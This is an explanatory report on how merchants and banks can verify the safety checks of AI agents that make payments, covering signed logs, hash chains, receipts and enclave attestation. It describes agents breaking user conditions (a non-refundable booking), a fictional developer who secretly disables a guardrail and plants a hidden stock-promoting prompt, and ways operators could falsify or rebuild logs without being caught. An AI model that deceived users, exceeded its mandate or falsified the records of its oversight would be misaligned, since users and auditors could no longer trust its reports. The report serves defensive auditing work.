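# Verifying the safety checks on AI agents that make payments

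## Background: agents that spend money, the checks on them and the parties to a payment

An AI agent is software that takes actions on someone's behalf, and a paying agent is one that makes purchases and transfers money. The company or person that runs the agent is its operator. Operators commonly run guardrails, which are programs that inspect an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. When an operator promises to screen every payment for fraud, or to read the cancellation terms before booking a hotel, it is making a claim about a guardrail. The parties that may need to check that claim, such as a merchant, a payment provider or a bank, are the operator's counterparties. They can usually see the payment but not the guardrail.

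Not every chatbot that talks about money is a paying agent. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, draws the line at the power to create or discharge an obligation. An assistant that merely explains a risk report falls outside it, while a simple script with authority over a wallet may fall inside. Once software can move money, Gong argues, the market needs to know who authorized the action, what mandate constrained it, which seller the agent chose, whether the service arrived and how anyone could reconstruct the events afterwards. (A mandate, in the payment systems described below, is a signed credential stating what an agent may buy or pay.)

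### Services in use in late 2026

The largest numbers come from China, where Alipay's AI Pay passed 100 million users on 23 February 2026 and processed more than 120 million transactions in the week of 5–11 February, according to its owner, Ant Group (2026). These figures include people ordering bubble tea or cinema tickets through an AI app, so they don't show how many payments went through without a human watching.

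American services are newer. On 17 September Mastercard introduced a virtual card that people can give to an agent so that it can buy things online without checking with them before each purchase (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). Google followed on 15 October with Universal Cart, which Ganapathy (2026) announced for Search and the Gemini app in *An intelligent new shopping cart*. It collects products from several retailers and takes payment through Google Pay, while each retailer remains the seller of record (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*). On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It was open at first only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

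Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production by late October and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, found that AI-driven commerce on the network remained low. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

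Most shoppers are wary too. In a survey commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of American and British fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under preset conditions. For now, people still approve many agent purchases. OpenAI expects users to eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and leave the purchases to the agent. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, thinks they should, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. If Wagman is right, guardrails will have to provide much of the protection that human approval provides today, and evidence about them will matter more.

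### From instruction to settlement

The running example is an invented case. A user lets an agent book a refundable hotel room for at most $400. The agent's operator advertises that it checks refund terms before the agent books. The agent books a non-refundable room for $385, and the user disputes the charge.

The agent first turns the instruction into a search with dates, a place, a maximum price and a refund condition. It then reads listings, picks a room and fills in the hotel's checkout form. The operator's guardrails should run at some point before the payment.

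*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes one way for an agent to pay. The user adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the business sees the real card details.

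From here the payment proceeds like an ordinary online card purchase. The hotel sends the token and the amount to its payment processor, the firm that handles card payments for merchants. The processor sends a request to the card network, which matches the token to the real card and forwards the request to the user's bank. The bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment, normally within seconds. The hotel receives the money, less fees, at settlement, often a day or more later, when the bank pays through the network.

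Each party sees a different slice of this. The details vary between services, but for the $385 room the usual picture is as follows.

| Party | What it sees | What it usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction, any approval screen, the booking confirmation, the line on the card statement | The pages the agent read, the guardrail's result |
| Operator | The instruction, the pages the agent read, the agent's steps, the guardrail's result | The hotel's internal records, the bank's reasons for approving |
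| Merchant (the hotel) | The order, the guest's name, the rate and terms it offered, the token | The words "refundable" and "at most $400" in the instruction |
| Payment processor | The amount, the merchant, the token, technical data about the checkout | The instruction, the guardrail's result |
| Card network | The amount, the merchant, the time, the token and the card behind it | The instruction, the room's refund terms |
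| User's bank | The account, the amount, the merchant's name and type of business, the time | The instruction, the room's refund terms, the guardrail's result |

Only the operator holds both the instruction and the guardrail's result. The bank that receives the user's complaint sees a $385 payment that looks like any other hotel charge. The operator may also be several companies. Gong points out that an agent can depend on another firm's model, an outside data provider and a separate wallet operator, so the question becomes whether every step that mattered stayed within the user's mandate.

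### Three kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule. For example, a $400 spending cap allows a $385 payment because the amount is not greater than $400. Mastercard's virtual card offers this kind of control, letting cardholders limit how much the agent spends or which retailers it buys from. A fixed rule is comparatively easy to verify because anyone who applies it to the same input will get the same answer. It is also narrow. A spending cap checks only the amount, so it cannot catch a bad refund term.

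A classifier is a model that estimates risk. Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier's invoice, and the bank details on it differ from last month's. A classifier might take in the invoice, the payment history and the covering email, return a fraud score of 0.93 and block the payment because the operator set the threshold at 0.80. Checking refund terms may well need a model too, since hotels word their cancellation policies in many ways. The result depends on the version of the model, the threshold and the exact text the model received, and the check can wrongly block a payment or wrongly allow one. OpenAI warns that risk systems can flag legitimate agent purchases as fraud, which leads to declined or cancelled orders.

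The remaining kind of check is a request for human approval, where the program holds the payment until a person answers. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, can find products and work through a checkout, but it asks the user for final approval of the purchase. The usefulness of this check depends on what the screen shows. A user who confirms "hotel room, $385" has approved a hotel and a price, but may not have seen that the room was non-refundable.

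Services can combine these checks. Alipay plans an AI wallet agent built on a trust system that covers an agent's identity, intent, authorization and behavior, according to TechNode's *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments* (2026). 李 (2026), reporting from the same event in *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单*, describes how the system handles payments. It completes a transaction that is trustworthy and within the user's authorization, asks the user when there is doubt, refuses when the agent has clearly overstepped, and keeps a traceable record.

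What a bank can verify also depends on who runs the guardrail. A bank that enforces a cap on its own virtual card can consult its own systems. In the room case, the refund check runs on the operator's side, so the bank has to rely on what the operator reports about the check.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

After the user disputes the $385, the operator might reply that "the payment passed our safety checks". That sentence can stand for any of four claims:

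1. The check ran.
2. The check was sound.
3. The user authorized the payment.
4. The payment matched what the user wanted.

A check ran if a certain program took a certain input before the payment and produced a certain result. It can run without being sound, which means being able to catch the problem it was meant to catch on the input it actually received. For example, suppose the refund check ran exactly as designed on the hotel's general policy page, which promised free cancellation, but the agent picked a cheaper rate that had its own terms. Even if the operator proved conclusively that the check ran, the proof would not help the user.

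The term "authorization" is confusing partly because card networks use it to mean the bank's approval of a payment request, which is separate from the user's consent. In the room case, whether the user consented is debatable, because the user allowed the agent to spend up to $400 on a room but also set a condition that the agent broke.

A user can clearly consent to an agent's payments and still not get what they wanted. Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family vacation. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. The user authorized every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the trip is not what the user asked for.

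Visa (2026) ran 22 AI models from 12 labs through 15 shopping challenges, in which a model had to work out a customer's needs from a conversation and decline to buy if nothing fitted. The models failed 42.8% of the runs; the best passed 82.2% of its attempts and the worst 28.9%. A model also fails if it picks the right product without uncovering enough information to justify the choice, so the failure rate is not exactly a rate of wrong purchases. Still, the results give little reason to assume that an authorized purchase is one the customer wanted.

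Product announcements can blur the distinctions between these claims. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises "a security check for every purchase". That check is the Face ID or fingerprint step, which is good evidence that the account holder approved the purchase (the third claim) but doesn't show that anyone inspected a hotel's cancellation terms. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a record of who authorized an agent and what it could buy, also concerns authorization. When *Fortune* asked who would be responsible for an incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorized purchase, Mastercard pointed back to that record and did not say who would ultimately bear responsibility if an agent bought something outside its instructions. A party could prove any of the four claims without establishing who bears the loss.

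### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A counterparty usually receives the evidence for these claims as a file, which anyone can edit. The standard defenses against tampering are much older than AI agents.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the file's hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing $385 to $384 in a booking record flips about half the bits. Finding a different file with the same hash by trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits. A bank that received only the hash on the day of the booking can therefore check, months later, whether the record the operator produces is the original. A hash does not reliably hide what is in the file. If the file contains only a whole-dollar price below $400,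 anyone with the hash can hash every possible price and find the match, so designers add a secret random number to the file before hashing it.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Signing combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can then check whether somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. This check does not show that the file's contents are true. An operator can sign "refund terms checked, passed" without having checked the terms. The signature still helps the bank, because the operator will find it hard to disown the statement later.

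A public key is only a long number, so it doesn't show whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular party. The issuer of the certificate also has a key, which may be certified by another certificate, and so on up to a root key that the verifier already trusts. Web browsers follow a certificate chain like this whenever they open a secure site. A careless issuer can certify an impostor, and a thief with a stolen private key can sign in the owner's name until the issuer revokes the certificate and verifiers learn of the revocation.

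Evidence is offline-checkable when a third party can verify it with public keys and published code, without asking the operator. A green tick on the operator's own website fails that test, because the operator controls what the page displays. With a signed file, an analyst at the user's bank could recompute the hash of the booking record, verify the signature, follow the certificates to a trusted root and compare the amount, merchant and time with the disputed charge. Without that last comparison, which is easy to forget, a valid file about another booking would pass. The analyst may still go online to fetch keys or a list of revoked certificates, but the file would verify even if the operator had gone out of business or stopped answering emails. A statement signed only by the operator can meet this standard even though nobody else vouches for its content. One attempt to address this is attestation,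 a statement signed under the key of a protected hardware or cloud platform.

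## What an operator's own records can show

In the hotel dispute, the bank will most likely receive an extract from the operator's own log. According to *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), every commercial product for monitoring agents collects its records inside the agent's software or elsewhere in the operator's infrastructure, so an operator whose conduct is in question also produces the record of it.

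Suppose the extract contains the line "14:03:41, refund check, passed". To rely on it, the bank has to believe five things:

- **Nothing is missing.** The check may have failed twice before it passed, and the extract may contain only the last run.
- **Nobody altered an entry.** The line may have read "failed" until the user complained.
- **Nobody invented an entry.** Software can write "passed" without running any check.
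- **The times are right.** The operator may have run the check a week later and dated it to the minute before the payment.
- **Everyone gets the same log.** The hotel may hold a version in which the user gave up the refund condition.

A log can fail these tests even when no one has been dishonest. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the software that runs an agent and usually also writes its log. One widely used coding harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, for this or one other reason. Everything in those records was true, but nothing in them showed that replies were missing.

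The same researchers had a language model audit the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. Neither it nor a second vendor's model found a framework that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Careful reading doesn't help much in spotting altered records. The team made one subtle change to each of 115 records and asked models and people whether the records had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the clean ones. A majority vote of human readers caught 37% of the altered copies.

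### Two precedents: PIN records and Horizon

Banks and courts have relied on faulty payment records before. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) showed that card records could wrongly list a PIN as verified. Banks had been refusing refunds by arguing that nobody can use a card without the correct PIN, according to EDRi's *Chip and PIN system proven to be flawed*. In one dispute over £9,500 of shop purchases, described on Finextra, American Express offered the till receipts as its only evidence that the customer's PIN had been entered correctly.

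The Horizon cases did far more damage. Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu ran for the British Post Office, and the Post Office held the people who ran its branches responsible for shortfalls that appeared in it. Bugs produced gains and losses that were illusory, and some employees of both companies knew it, as the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded in 2025. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 at around 1,000. (English law presumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains; a later section takes up the burden of proof.)

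A small dispute at the Post Office is especially relevant to agent logs. In October 2012 its management data recorded that the postmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. The Post Office charged him for it and he paid, but he denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. When somebody finally consulted the audit data, a separate and more detailed store, it showed that he was right. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court judge in the postmasters' civil case called the audit data the best evidence available and could see no justifiable reason for the Post Office's reluctance to consult it in serious disputes.

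Even the better record depended on the people with access to the system. Until 2012, everyone in Fujitsu's support team had far wider permissions than they should have had and could do whatever they wanted in the branch database, and Fujitsu had not told the Post Office. A user in dispute with an agent's operator could face both a convenient summary that is wrong and an underlying log that the operator's staff can edit.

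### From a plain log to a hash chain

A plain log is a text file or a database table. Anyone who can write to it can cause all five failures without leaving a trace in the log.

If the operator signs each entry, people without the signing key cannot alter or invent entries unnoticed. If the bank and the hotel hold signed entries that contradict each other, they can show that the operator signed both. But the operator can still sign a false entry or give an entry a false time. It can also delete an entry unnoticed, because the signatures on the others remain valid.

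Hash-linking addresses that last weakness by including each entry's hash in the next entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, gives a typical design. Each row of the log stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which is computed from the sequence number, the previous hash and the row's content. A checking program recomputes the hashes from the first row onwards and reports where the chain first breaks.

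Suppose that in the hotel case the refund check actually failed, and a bug let the agent pay anyway. The log then has three entries. (The hashes here are made up and shortened to four characters.)

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for a refundable room, at most $400 | none | a91c |
| 2 | Refund check: failed | a91c | 5e07 |
| 3 | Payment of $385 sent | 5e07 | c3d8 |

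After the complaint, an employee changes "failed" to "passed" in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 becomes 7b42, but entry 3 still contains 5e07, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. To hide the change, the employee has to put 7b42 into entry 3, which changes the hash of entry 3 to 19fa. If the operator signs its entries, entries 2 and 3 also need new signatures. Someone with the signing key can do this in a moment, and the rebuilt chain will pass verification. A hash chain on its own therefore exposes edits and deletions only when the person making them cannot rebuild the chain, and the operator usually can rebuild it.

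The operator can make such rewriting detectable by giving the latest hash, called the head of the log, to an outside party. If the operator sent c3d8 to the bank on the day of the booking, the bank can later recompute the chain up to entry 3, get 19fa instead, and know that someone has rewritten the log. The bank won't learn what the original entry contained unless somebody kept a copy.

A head only protects the entries that existed when the outsider received it. If the bank had received only the head after entry 1, a91c, that head would still match the rebuilt chain, and the bank wouldn't notice the change to entry 2. An operator that sends out its head once a day can therefore change an entry undetected for up to a day after writing it. The same interval limits backdating, because an entry written in March can't be covered by a head that the bank received in January. An operator that shows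 different logs to different people also risks being caught, but only if those people compare their heads.

The recipient must also be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that anyone relying on an append-only log inside the operator's own trust domain still has to trust the operator. For example, a locked storage folder in the operator's cloud account may stop a careless employee from changing the records, but the bank would still have to take the operator's word that the lock was on.

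To protect privacy, an operator may have to erase a user's data from a long-lived log without breaking the log's hash chain. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the hashes cover a digest of the content, so the operator can make the content unrecoverable and the chain will still verify. The log can then still show what was decided, but not the full material behind the decision.

### Entries that nobody wrote

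None of these measures helps if an entry was false or missing from the start. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a coding harness falsify its log as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a log design that combines hash chains with records on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

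*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this limit is general. For example, an operator might claim to screen every payment for fraud. In one possible history, the agent made two payments and the operator screened both. In another, the agent also made a third payment, which the operator neither screened nor logged. The log, its signatures and any log head given to an outsider are identical in the two histories, so a method that uses only these records must return the same verdict for both. Because the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

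In Zhao's worked case, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm supplies a signed, hash-linked log that passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The auditor still can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account.

One confirmed email without an approval is enough to disprove such a claim, provided the approval records are complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs a record that the operator doesn't write and that would have shown any violation. Zhao's model also assumes some honesty from the operator, who may leave things out but never records an action that did not happen. In a payment dispute, the bank also has to consider that the operator may have recorded safety checks that never took place.

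A payment missing from the operator's log is easier to detect than a missing email, because the bank has its own list of charges to the user's card. Comparing that list with the log could prove, for example, that a $385 payment is missing. But the bank has no such list of refund checks, so the comparison couldn't show whether a check logged as "passed" had actually passed.

Dai and colleagues added a second log to narrow this gap. A separate process, which the harness could not control, logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs started and the files changed. They then compared the two logs in both directions. The comparison found all 28 falsified records. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

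These were short coding tasks, and the design assumes that the operator, who runs the ledger, is honest. The researchers did find one possible source of evidence that the operator doesn't control. The model provider had kept its own copies of all 708 model calls in that later test, and they matched the ledger byte for byte. If a refund check is itself a call to an outside model, the provider's copy could help show that the call took place.

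### Proof of Execution

An operator can also design an agent so that no payment can go out until its approval is on file. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes such a design and reports on a prototype. It divides an execution into three parts. The contract states whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which policy applies and for how long. The event stream is a signed, hash-linked record of what happened. The replay context contains what a verifier needs to run the task again, such as the versions of the model and the policy, the random seeds, and copies of the web pages and tool responses the agent read.

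The design has four components. The planner, usually a language model, proposes an action. The design treats its proposals as untrusted because text on a malicious web page can influence them. The gateway compares the proposal with the contract and signs a decision to allow or deny it. The effector carries out allowed actions and is the only component with the credentials to do so. The recorder signs each event and links it to the one before. In the hotel case, the contract would have to include the refund condition in a form the gateway can test. The effector would then send the card token only after the gateway had allowed the booking and the recorder had confirmed that the event was stored.

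Afterwards a validator checks that the record is well formed and that five conditions hold, which Rhodes and Kang call invariants:

1. The gateway signed one opening approval while the contract was in force and unrevoked, and every action with an outside effect follows from it.
2. Each such action also has its own earlier approval from the gateway, under the same contract and with a scope that covers the action.
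3. Nothing that follows from a denial has any effect.
4. Each event contains the hash of the previous one, the recorder's signatures verify, and the sequence numbers only go up.
5. The hash of the context declared for each event matches the replay context.

If everything passes, the system issues a certificate signed with the gateway's key. Rhodes and Kang imagine an agent that is allowed to look up share prices but tries to place an order, which the gateway denies. If the record then shows a trade on that branch, the third invariant fails. But if the trade happens and is never recorded, the validator can't detect it, and all five invariants may still hold.

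The guarantee therefore depends on seven assumptions, labelled A1 to A7.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Nobody can forge signatures | A break in the signature scheme |
| A2 | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | A break in the hash function |
| A3 | One logical gateway makes the decisions, and its signing key is safe | An insider signs a false approval |
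| A4 | The recorder's key is safe, and its sequence numbers and times never run backwards | An insider signs a rewritten history |
| A5 | The recorder seals an event before each lasting change or outside effect | A payment made with a leaked credential |
| A6 | The record declares every input that affects an action | An exchange rate that nobody captured |
| A7 | The recorder's clock never runs backwards within a record | A clock reset |

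The main theorem limits the chance that an attacker can produce a record that passes validation although the system broke one of its promises, for example by paying without approval. The full bound has separate terms for forged signatures and hash collisions. With sound cryptography these are negligible, which leaves

P(valid record, broken promise) ≤ negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The last three terms are the probabilities that an action goes unrecorded (A5 fails), that an input goes undeclared (A6 fails), and that the clock malfunctions (A7 fails). Rhodes and Kang state that these depend on how well a company runs its systems, not on the strength of its cryptography.

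The unrecorded actions matter most for payments. If 1 payment in 1,000 goes unrecorded, 100,000 payments will leave about 100 gaps, and longer keys or stronger signatures won't remove any of them. If the gaps fall at random, a log covering 1,000 payments has about a 37% chance of being complete (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). The gaps may not be random, because someone who wants to hide a payment will choose which one to leave out.

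Rhodes and Kang offer a way to shrink this term. They prove that the record is complete if only the effector's credentials can produce lasting changes, the effector always waits for the recorder's confirmation before acting, and the recorder's key is safe. But a card token copied into a test script would break the first condition, and a bank has no easy way to check that no such copy exists.

A3 and A4 are a bigger problem for an outsider. They don't appear in the bound because the theorem assumes both keys are safe. An operator that runs both the gateway and the recorder can sign an approval that never took place and seal it into a valid record. Rhodes and Kang consider an attacker that can take over the planner but does not hold these keys. Their design therefore protects an operator from its own misled agent much better than it protects a bank from the operator.

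The running costs look small. Rhodes and Kang compared direct tool calls with calls through their system, averaging 1,000 trials for each workload.

| Workload | Direct call | With Proof of Execution | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five-step task | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| 50 parallel actions | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The system adds about 2.7 milliseconds to the minimal flow, which nobody would notice in a card payment that takes a second or more to approve. A standard record of eight events compresses to about 1.1 KB. The paper is inconsistent about what this figure includes, but the storage results leave out the captured web pages and tool responses. A verifier would need these to replay the task, and they may add ten to a hundred times as much data for an agent that reads long documents.

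The validator also rejected all the tampered records that Rhodes and Kang gave it, 10,000 for each type of attack, and none of the untouched ones. This is limited evidence of security, because the attacks broke exactly the links and approvals that the validator checks. Rhodes and Kang say the results confirm that the mechanism works, not that it is secure. Both work for AlphaBitCore, whose engineers helped design it. They ran the prototype on a single machine, and have not yet measured it across several machines or tested whether replay still works after a month in storage.

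Even a perfect record would show only that the agent stayed within its contract. If the contract for the hotel booking set a $400 limit but left out the refund condition, the $385 booking would receive a valid certificate.

### Signed receipts for single decisions

An operator can also issue a small signed file, or receipt, for each decision, which is easier to hand to a bank than a whole log. Several projects have defined receipt formats since 2024. Figuera surveyed these formats and found that the signing key is usually held on the operator's side. The agent platform signs in one format, the agent itself in another, and the operator's gateway in a third. Figuera's own proposal, which a later section covers, gives the key to the service that the agent calls.

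*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) is a good example of the operator-signed kind. Chueayen, who works at Aqta Technologies, published it on 8 August as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that expires after six months. Despite the word "attestation" in the title, the format doesn't require protected hardware.

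A receipt contains the hash of the request, the names of the model and the policies applied, the outcome, a timestamp, and the issuer's public key and signature. To check it, a verifier confirms that the fields are in order and compares the public key with one obtained separately, in case an impostor made the receipt. The verifier then rebuilds the exact bytes that the issuer signed and verifies the signature.

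The outcome field records whether the issuer let the request go to the model, blocked it, or stopped it because the agent seemed stuck in a loop. In the hotel case, a receipt could record that the operator allowed a request containing the hotel's terms to reach the model, but it has no standard field for what the model concluded or whether the agent then paid.

Chueayen is unusually clear about the format's limits. The format isn't meant to show that a decision was correct, safe or lawful, and it doesn't define the policies it names. Receipts can be linked in a chain, but an issuer can still leave a decision out. The issuer also chooses the time stated in the receipt, so a valid signature confirms that the issuer stated that time but doesn't prove that it signed the receipt then. The July version said that a reader could verify "what was decided". In the August version, posted two weeks later,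 Chueayen narrowed this to what the issuer's key attested was decided.

The theft of an operator's signing key can cast doubt on receipts signed years earlier. Suppose a thief obtains the key in 2029 and uses it to sign a receipt dated October 2026. The forgery passes the same verification as a genuine receipt from that month, so a bank that first sees both in 2029 can't tell them apart. The operator could also cite the theft to disown a genuine receipt that has become inconvenient. A bank that received the genuine receipt in 2026, or a log head that covers it, can rely on its own dated copy. Otherwise, it needs third-party evidence of when the receipt existed, such as an entry in a public log.

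The receipt's signature also can't show that the model and policies named in the receipt actually ran. Chueayen leaves it to attestation by protected hardware to show that the named model ran.

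## Proving that a guardrail program ran, with protected hardware

Protected hardware addresses the main weakness of operator-signed receipts by taking the signing key away from the operator. The computer measures the program it loads, and a key controlled by a cloud company or chip maker signs the measurement. A bank that receives the signed measurement has to trust the cloud company or chip maker about which program ran, rather than the operator whose conduct is in dispute.

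### How a computer reports which program it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a computer. It typically encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only for computation, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. The data and code inside should therefore stay intact even if an attacker controls the operating system. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them to customers as "confidential computing".

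Several of the systems built for agents run on Nitro Enclaves, the version that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells. A Nitro Enclave has no permanent storage and no network connection of its own, and nobody can log in to it. According to AWS, everything that enters or leaves goes through a single channel to its host machine.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside an enclave. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, which sets out the standard terms, describes an attester that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that appraises the evidence, and a relying party that decides whether to deal with the attester. One of its examples is a bank system that transacts with another system only if that system is known to be in a good state. In the hotel case, the operator's enclave would be the attester. The hotel or the user's bank would be the relying party, and could verify the evidence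 itself or leave that to a specialist.

The evidence starts with a measurement, which is a hash of the software that the enclave loaded. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists the several measurements that Nitro produces, including one for the whole image file, one for the Linux kernel and boot files, and one for the applications. Changing a single line of a guardrail changes the applications' measurement. An enclave started in debug mode reports measurements of all zeros, which a verifier has to reject.

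A program inside the enclave can then request an attestation document from the Nitro Hypervisor, the AWS software that separates the virtual machines on a server. The document contains the measurements, the time, and a chain of certificates leading to AWS's root certificate. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* also lists three optional fields, one of which holds data that the program chooses. AWS signs this data without interpreting it. The program can use this field to tie the document to a specific answer or purchase.

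Old documents are awkward to verify. AWS tells verifiers to check that every certificate in the chain is valid on the current date, and to turn off revocation list checks. That suits a service that must decide immediately whether to trust an enclave. But a bank that opens the document three months after the booking may find that the lower certificates have expired, although the root lasts until 2049. The bank would then have to check whether they were valid at the time stated in the document, or rely on a dated copy from someone who verified it that day.

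### Proof-of-Guardrail, step by step

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied attestation to guardrails in March. Their concern is a developer who advertises a guardrail and then skips or misconfigures it. (The developer here is what a payment dispute would call the operator.)

Sahara AI's project page for *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* illustrates this with a fictional investment assistant, ALICE Finance Copilot, which promises fact-checked answers. Its developer has secretly turned off the fact-checking and written a hidden prompt that tells the model to promote ALICE's own stock. A user who asks about the stock sees only a confident recommendation to buy.

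The developer could settle the matter by publishing the whole agent, but prompts and other parts of an agent are often trade secrets. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the software in two. A public wrapper program, f, contains the guardrail, g, and its settings. The agent, A, stays private. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The developer loads f into the enclave, and the platform records its measurement, m.
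2. The developer loads A, which m does not cover.
3. The user sends an input, x. The wrapper runs the agent on it and applies the guardrail to the inputs, the agent's tool calls and its outputs. The result is a response, r = g(x, A).
4. The wrapper computes a commitment, d = Hash(x, r), and requests an attestation document that contains both m and d.
5. The user receives the response and the signed document.

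The user, or anyone else who has x and r, then checks that the signature leads back to the platform's root certificate, that the measurement m matches the one expected for the published wrapper, and that the hash of x and r equals d.

The signature shows that a genuine enclave produced the document, and m shows that the enclave had loaded f. Anyone can read the code of f and see that it applies the guardrail before it lets a response out. The commitment ties the document to this particular response. Anyone can check this evidence offline, without asking the developer anything. But concluding that g ran because f was loaded depends on somebody having read f correctly.

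The team built a prototype around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on its owner's behalf, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. A small server inside the enclave is the agent's only route to a language model. Every prompt, tool call and reply passes through that server, which applies the guardrail.

In a demonstration on Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and asks for an attestation of the answer. The agent advises against it and lists a few details of the attestation, including the line "tee_verified: true". Any chatbot could type that line, so the evidence is the full attestation document, which the user has to request with a separate command.

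Unlike the design, the demonstration leaves x out of the commitment, so a document for the answer "No" doesn't show which question the agent was answering. The third check can also mislead users, because Sahara AI tells them to hash a copy of the response that arrives with the document. In the conversation printed in the paper, that copy opens with "Do not put the whole", after the initial "No", while the chat message opens with "You should not put the entire $20,000". The advice appears to be the same, but a user who hashed only the attached copy wouldn't notice that the texts differ.

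### Tampering tests, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected the tampering in every trial. The tests are good evidence that the prototype performs its three checks correctly, but they don't cover a developer who tries to get past the guardrail without changing its code.

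To measure delay, the team used two guardrails. They ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, on examples from ToxicChat, a dataset of chat messages. Loki extracts factual claims from an answer and searches the web to verify them. They ran it on FacTool-KBQA, a set of factual questions.

| Task | In the enclave | Ordinary machine | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (ToxicChat) | 546.7 ms | 421.2 ms | 29.7% |
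| Writing the response (ToxicChat) | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki (FacTool-KBQA) | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing the response (FacTool-KBQA) | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Producing the attestation document took another 97.8 ms, and verifying it took 5.1 ms. Together with the extra time for the guardrail (about 126 ms) and the response (about 778 ms), this adds about one second to a ToxicChat request, raising the total from roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. The estimate is rough because response times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1,663 ms in the enclave.

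Jin and colleagues consider this acceptable for chatbots. A shopper would probably accept it too, since the agent has already spent time searching and comparing. The fact-checking guardrail would be harder to fit into a checkout, because it takes about 16 seconds on an ordinary machine and the enclave adds more than four seconds.

The enclave also needs a larger computer, because the guardrail and everything it depends on must fit in memory. The machine in the experiment costs $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one that can run OpenClaw. That is 18.5 times as much, or about $138 instead of $7.50 for a 30-day month. An operator that handles 100 payments an hour would pay about a fifth of a cent per payment for the machine, not including model charges.

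### What a valid proof leaves open

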